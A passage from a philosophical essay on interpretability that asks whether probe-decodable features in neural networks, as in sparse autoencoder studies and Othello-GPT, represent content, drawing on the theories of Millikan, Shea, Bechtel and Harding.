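In principle, a complete record of a feature's activations may not determine its effects. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a result of this kind in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* As a simplified case, suppose that a model's activations are pairs of numbers, and that the second number is always zero on ordinary text. In model A, the output is the first number. In model B, it is the first number plus five times the second. No observation on ordinary text can distinguish the two models. But if an experimenter raises the second number by 1, model A's output stays the same and model B's rises by 5.

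Guo and colleagues then measured how far the two kinds of evidence differ in four pairings of a language model with an autoencoder. For each feature, they predicted how ablating it would change the probability of the right answer, once with a linear probe and once with the gradient, which measures how the model's output responds to small changes in its activations. Where ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, and the probe in 17 to 35 per cent. The probe may have done worse partly because a probe that reads only the last token of a prompt predicts no change when a feature is active only at earlier tokens.

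One of their examples is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", after which the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that ranked first on the observational evidence barely changed this probability, while ablating the one ranked twenty-third raised it to 0.403.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. They gave a version of Gemma 2 factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and ranked an autoencoder's features in two ways: by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would have produced fewer than one.

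Ablating features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer for 13 per cent of statements when there were 16 such features, and for 27 per cent when there were 54. Ablating features that only the probe ranked highly changed 6 per cent of answers, and ablating random features changed 1 per cent. But when Tiwari and colleagues chose features by how active they were as well as by their alignment with the probe, ablating them changed 17.6 per cent of answers. So a feature's alignment with a probe is a poor guide to whether the model uses it, but adding information about when the feature is active makes the guide considerably better.

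Even the features that changed the answers may not represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, ablating 16 of the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 in the other direction. If the model was following the instruction to deceive and used these features as a sign that the statement was true, they should have pushed it towards "False". Their effect fits the directive content *answer "True"* at least as well as the descriptive content *this statement is true*.

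Some features have effects that vary with context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues removed the same feature in many contexts and compared how the scores of possible next tokens changed. Few features had a consistent effect. The effects were more orderly for features involved in recalling facts, such as which country a city is in, than for those involved in tasks like copying. In a copying task, the prompt repeats a string of random words, and the model has to supply the word that followed the string the first time. Any feature that helps with this will promote a different word in each prompt.

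A feature can have a definite content even if its effects vary. My belief that there is an umbrella in the closet leads me to do different things on different days, and a feature could likewise mean *copy what came next last time* in every prompt. But variable effects make the content harder to find by looking at output tokens. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes other features that this method misses. They affect which earlier tokens a later token attends to, and may not be associated with any recognisable input or output token.

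### Four units and four theories

The theories disagree about some combinations of selectivity and use and agree about others. Imagine four copies of a network that opens a dog flap when its camera sees a dog, and consider one unit in each copy:

- The *working* unit fires for 90 per cent of dogs and about 1 per cent of other images. Later layers open the flap when it fires, and training strengthened these connections because doing so let dogs in.
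- The *idle* unit fires for the same images, but its outgoing weights have always been zero.
- The *blinded* unit used to be a working unit. A new lens now distorts the images, so it fires for one image in ten whether or not there is a dog. Later layers still open the flap when it fires.
- The *stray* unit also fires for one image in ten, regardless of dogs, and has never had any effect on the flap.

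On the covariation theory in the table, current selective covariation is both necessary and sufficient for content. Shea's view is his 2007 infotel-semantics, and Bechtel's is his 2011 control account.

| Unit | Covariation theory | Millikan | Shea | Bechtel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working (selective, used) | Represents a dog | Represents a dog | Represents a dog | Represents a dog |
| Idle (selective, unused) | Represents a dog | No content, as it has no consumer | Does not meet his conditions | Not a representation, as it regulates nothing |
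| Blinded (not selective, used) | Does not represent a dog | Represents a dog, often falsely | Does not meet his conditions, unless the domain includes the training images | Represents a dog, often wrongly, as the flap still needs that information |
| Stray (not selective, unused) | Does not represent a dog | No content | Does not meet his conditions | Not a representation |

The idle unit tests whether covariation is enough for content, and the blinded unit tests whether present covariation is necessary. Nearly all the experiments on trained networks concern idle units or similar cases. They give good reasons to distinguish information that can be decoded from a network from information that the network uses, but they provide little evidence about whether a state can represent something it doesn't covary with.

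An experimenter could easily make a blinded unit by changing the lens. All four theories would predict that the flap opens for cats and stays closed for many dogs. They differ only over whether the unit has then made a mistake.

None of the four units has been in use throughout training without ever covarying with dogs. Gradient descent makes such a unit unlikely, at least in simple cases. Let *h* be the unit's activation and *t* the target, which is 1 for a dog and 0 otherwise. If the next layer just multiplies *h* by a weight *v* and adds a constant, the value of *v* that gives the smallest average squared error is:

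*v* = covariance(*h*, *t*) / variance(*h*)

If *h* is unrelated to the presence of a dog, the covariance is zero, so training pushes *v* towards zero and the unit stops having any effect. The next layer therefore keeps using the unit because of past covariation, much as past covariation made the scrubwrens' alarm call worth heeding. With more complicated consumers, a unit can be useful without covarying with the target, like the one that detects red on the left. But that unit was useful only because it covaried with its own content.

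### Harding's conditions

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into tests. She divides a network into an upstream part that produces activations and a downstream part that uses them, and proposes three criteria for when the activations represent a property Z:

1. Information: the activations carry information about Z.
2. Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
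3. Misrepresentation: it is possible for an activation to misrepresent Z.

She describes them as building blocks that different theories could use in their own ways, and not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

We can test whether activations carry information about Z by checking whether a probe can predict Z from them on new inputs. The probe's average loss cannot be lower than the uncertainty about Z that remains once the activations are known. Suppose Z is whether an image contains a dog, and 100 out of 1,000 images do. The initial uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, so a probe with an average loss of 0.15 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.32 bits about Z. A loss of 0.47 bits would not show whether the activations carry information about Z, because a better probe might have a lower loss.

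To test use, an experimenter alters an activation so that no plausible probe can read Z from it as well as before, while probes for other properties give nearly the same results. If the model uses Z, its output should then get worse in a way that fits Z. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If it uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring both probabilities closer to 50 per cent. If the model switches to "was" instead, the experimenter has probably disturbed information about tense.

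The test for misrepresentation is to correct the activation and see whether the output improves. Harding imagines a language model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while keeping everything else the same, should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

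The information criterion applies to a pattern of activations over a range of inputs, so a single activation can be wrong while the pattern remains informative. The criterion is therefore a version of reading 1 (present covariation), and whether a unit meets it depends on which inputs belong to the task. The blinded unit meets it if the task includes the images from before the lens was changed, but fails if the task includes only later images.

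*Representation in large language models* objects that task-specific criteria make attributions of content less general and so less useful for explanation. It also omits the misrepresentation criterion, on the grounds that calling a state a representation or a misrepresentation doesn't by itself explain why a system succeeds or fails. That is true, but Harding's test also helps locate the fault. If correcting the activation repairs the output, the fault lay in what the activation indicated. If the activation was already correct, the fault lies elsewhere, perhaps in how the downstream part used it.

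In *Use and usability*, Baker and colleagues sort concepts of representation into three levels. At Level 1, a representation is any state that carries information. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that some later stage could read. Researchers often take success with a linear probe as a sign that the format is readable. Level 3 requires that the system actually use the state. In Huang and Chang's counting network, the object tokens in the final layers represent the count at Level 2, but only the tokens that change the answer represent it at Level 3. Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, since each suits different research.

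The levels also differ in what counts as an error. At Level 1, a state cannot misrepresent. At Level 2, an error is relative to a researcher's hypothesis about what the system is trying to do. Suppose electrical sockets with face-like markings activate a brain region as faces do. If we assume the region's task is to find other people, it misrepresents the sockets, but without such an assumption it might represent *a face or something face-like*. At Level 3, a state misrepresents when it makes the system act as if something false were true, as when a robot's hand closes on empty air. Baker and colleagues also describe misuse, in which the state contains the right information but a later stage handles it wrongly.

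### The board inside an Othello network

Goldstein and Levinstein use Othello-GPT as their main example of probing, because probes make sense as a test of representation if representing involves carrying information. The network's states carry information about each square, but that doesn't by itself show that the network uses that information, so the experiments that alter those states matter more. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of altering an activity pattern that a linear probe reads as *black tile on e4*.

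The opening position shows what such an experiment could reveal. White has discs on d4 and e5, Black has discs on e4 and d5, and Black moves first. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. Black can play c4, which traps the white disc on d4 against the black one on e4. Black's other legal moves are d3, e6 and f5.

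Suppose an experimenter changes the pattern for e4 from black to white and leaves the rest of the network's states alone. On the altered board, c4 and e6 would no longer be legal, because both depend on a black disc at e4. The move f3 would become legal, since it would trap the new white disc against the black one on d5. The moves d3 and f5 would stay legal. If the network's probabilities change in this way, its later layers are using the pattern as a stand-in for a black disc on e4. The altered position can't occur in a real game, so the network couldn't have memorised the answer from the records.

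The notions that run through Millikan's theory then apply as follows:

| Notion | In the Othello network |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | The activation pattern for e4 at a certain layer after a certain move |
| Producer | The earlier layers, which compute the pattern from the list of moves |
| Consumer | The later layers, which turn the patterns for all the squares into probabilities for the next move |
| Success | Giving a high probability to the move that comes next in the record |
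| Condition that explains success | There is a black disc on e4, which makes some moves legal and others not |
| Error | The pattern occurs when e4 is empty or has a white disc |

In a long game, the earlier layers might fail to register that the disc on e4 had turned black. The pattern would then wrongly represent e4 as white, and the network might give c4 too low a probability. Following Harding, an experimenter could correct the pattern and see whether c4 became more likely.

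Many errors wouldn't change the output, though. If no legal move depended on e4 at that point, the network would predict just as well if it represented e4 as the wrong colour. An illegal prediction might also come from misuse, where the network represents every square correctly but has a fault in the layers that work out which moves are legal. So researchers can't measure how often the network misrepresents the board just by counting illegal predictions.

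The content may also be slightly different from the one in the table. The pattern might mean *the player to move has a disc on e4*, which is equivalent to a black disc on e4 when it is Black's turn and a white disc there when it is White's. Someone who recorded the network only on Black's turns couldn't tell the two contents apart, but recordings on White's turns would easily distinguish them. In this case, good data on covariation would settle the content more directly than an experiment on use.

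### From an effect to a function

Ablation and steering (adding a feature's direction to the activations) show what a feature can do in the finished network. On Millikan's theory, a feature's function also depends on why training kept it. When Zhou and colleagues ablated single units, accuracy on a few unrelated classes rose slightly, so those units must have been lowering it in the intact network. Lowering accuracy is not their function, just as making a noise is not the heart's, because the units survived training on account of the classes they helped with.

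Another problem is that steering can produce activations that the network would never produce by itself. Guo and colleagues found that their steering changes lay almost entirely outside the range of variation among the prompts in each group. Each group had at most eleven prompts, so the training data may well have varied more widely. But if a steered activation never occurred in training, its effect can't have helped to reduce the loss. The effect could still be one that the feature is supposed to have, if it follows from a rule that training favoured, just as bees' flight after a new dance follows from a rule that natural selection favoured. It could also be an accident of pushing the network too far, like the leg movement caused by a strong current through a muscle.

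To learn more about a feature's function, a researcher could ablate it while running the network on its training data and see which examples the network then gets wrong. Copies of the network saved during training would show whether the connections to the feature grew stronger while it was helping with those examples. The researcher could also change the training itself, as Leavitt and Morcos did. If the network learns to do without the feature once it no longer helps, the network probably kept the feature because of that benefit.

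Bechtel's later account requires less, because a state qualifies as a representation mostly by affecting what the network currently controls. But not every effect counts. Flooding a governor with oil would change the engine's speed, but an engineer would learn little from that about what the governor's arms stand for.

### Why errors are hard to find

The online dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raises the disjunction problem for researchers who study networks. An activation pattern that responds to horses, and to some cows at night, may seem to represent both animals when it represents only horses and is sometimes wrong. The two speakers suggest looking at what training optimised the pattern to do, although one of them doubts that this is the best account of purpose.

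A commenter on the dialogue prefers, much as Piccinini does, to look at what the observer goes on to predict. Researchers can apply this test without any record of the network's training, but it works only if the pattern leads to predictions specific enough to be wrong.

The choice between these approaches matters for the dog unit that fires for 90 dogs and 10 wolves. Suppose later layers output "dog" whenever it fires. If the training labels distinguished dogs from wolves, that output increased the loss for the 10 wolves, and training kept the unit because it reduced the loss for the 90 dogs. On Millikan's theory, the unit's content is then *dog*, and it is wrong about the wolves. If the wolves had also been labeled "dog", all 100 firings would have reduced the loss, and the content would plausibly be *dog or wolf*, with no errors.

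Two networks could reach the same weights from these different labels. Every recording, probe and ablation would then give the same results in both, yet the unit would misrepresent wolves in only one of them. Harding's test can distinguish the two cases only because the experimenter specifies the task. Changing the unit's activation for a wolf improves the answer if the task is to separate wolves from dogs, and makes it worse if the task is to group them together. On Bechtel's account, whether the unit misrepresents wolves would depend instead on what the network now controls. If the network opens a flap for the family dog, opening it for a wolf would be an error, whatever labels it was trained on.
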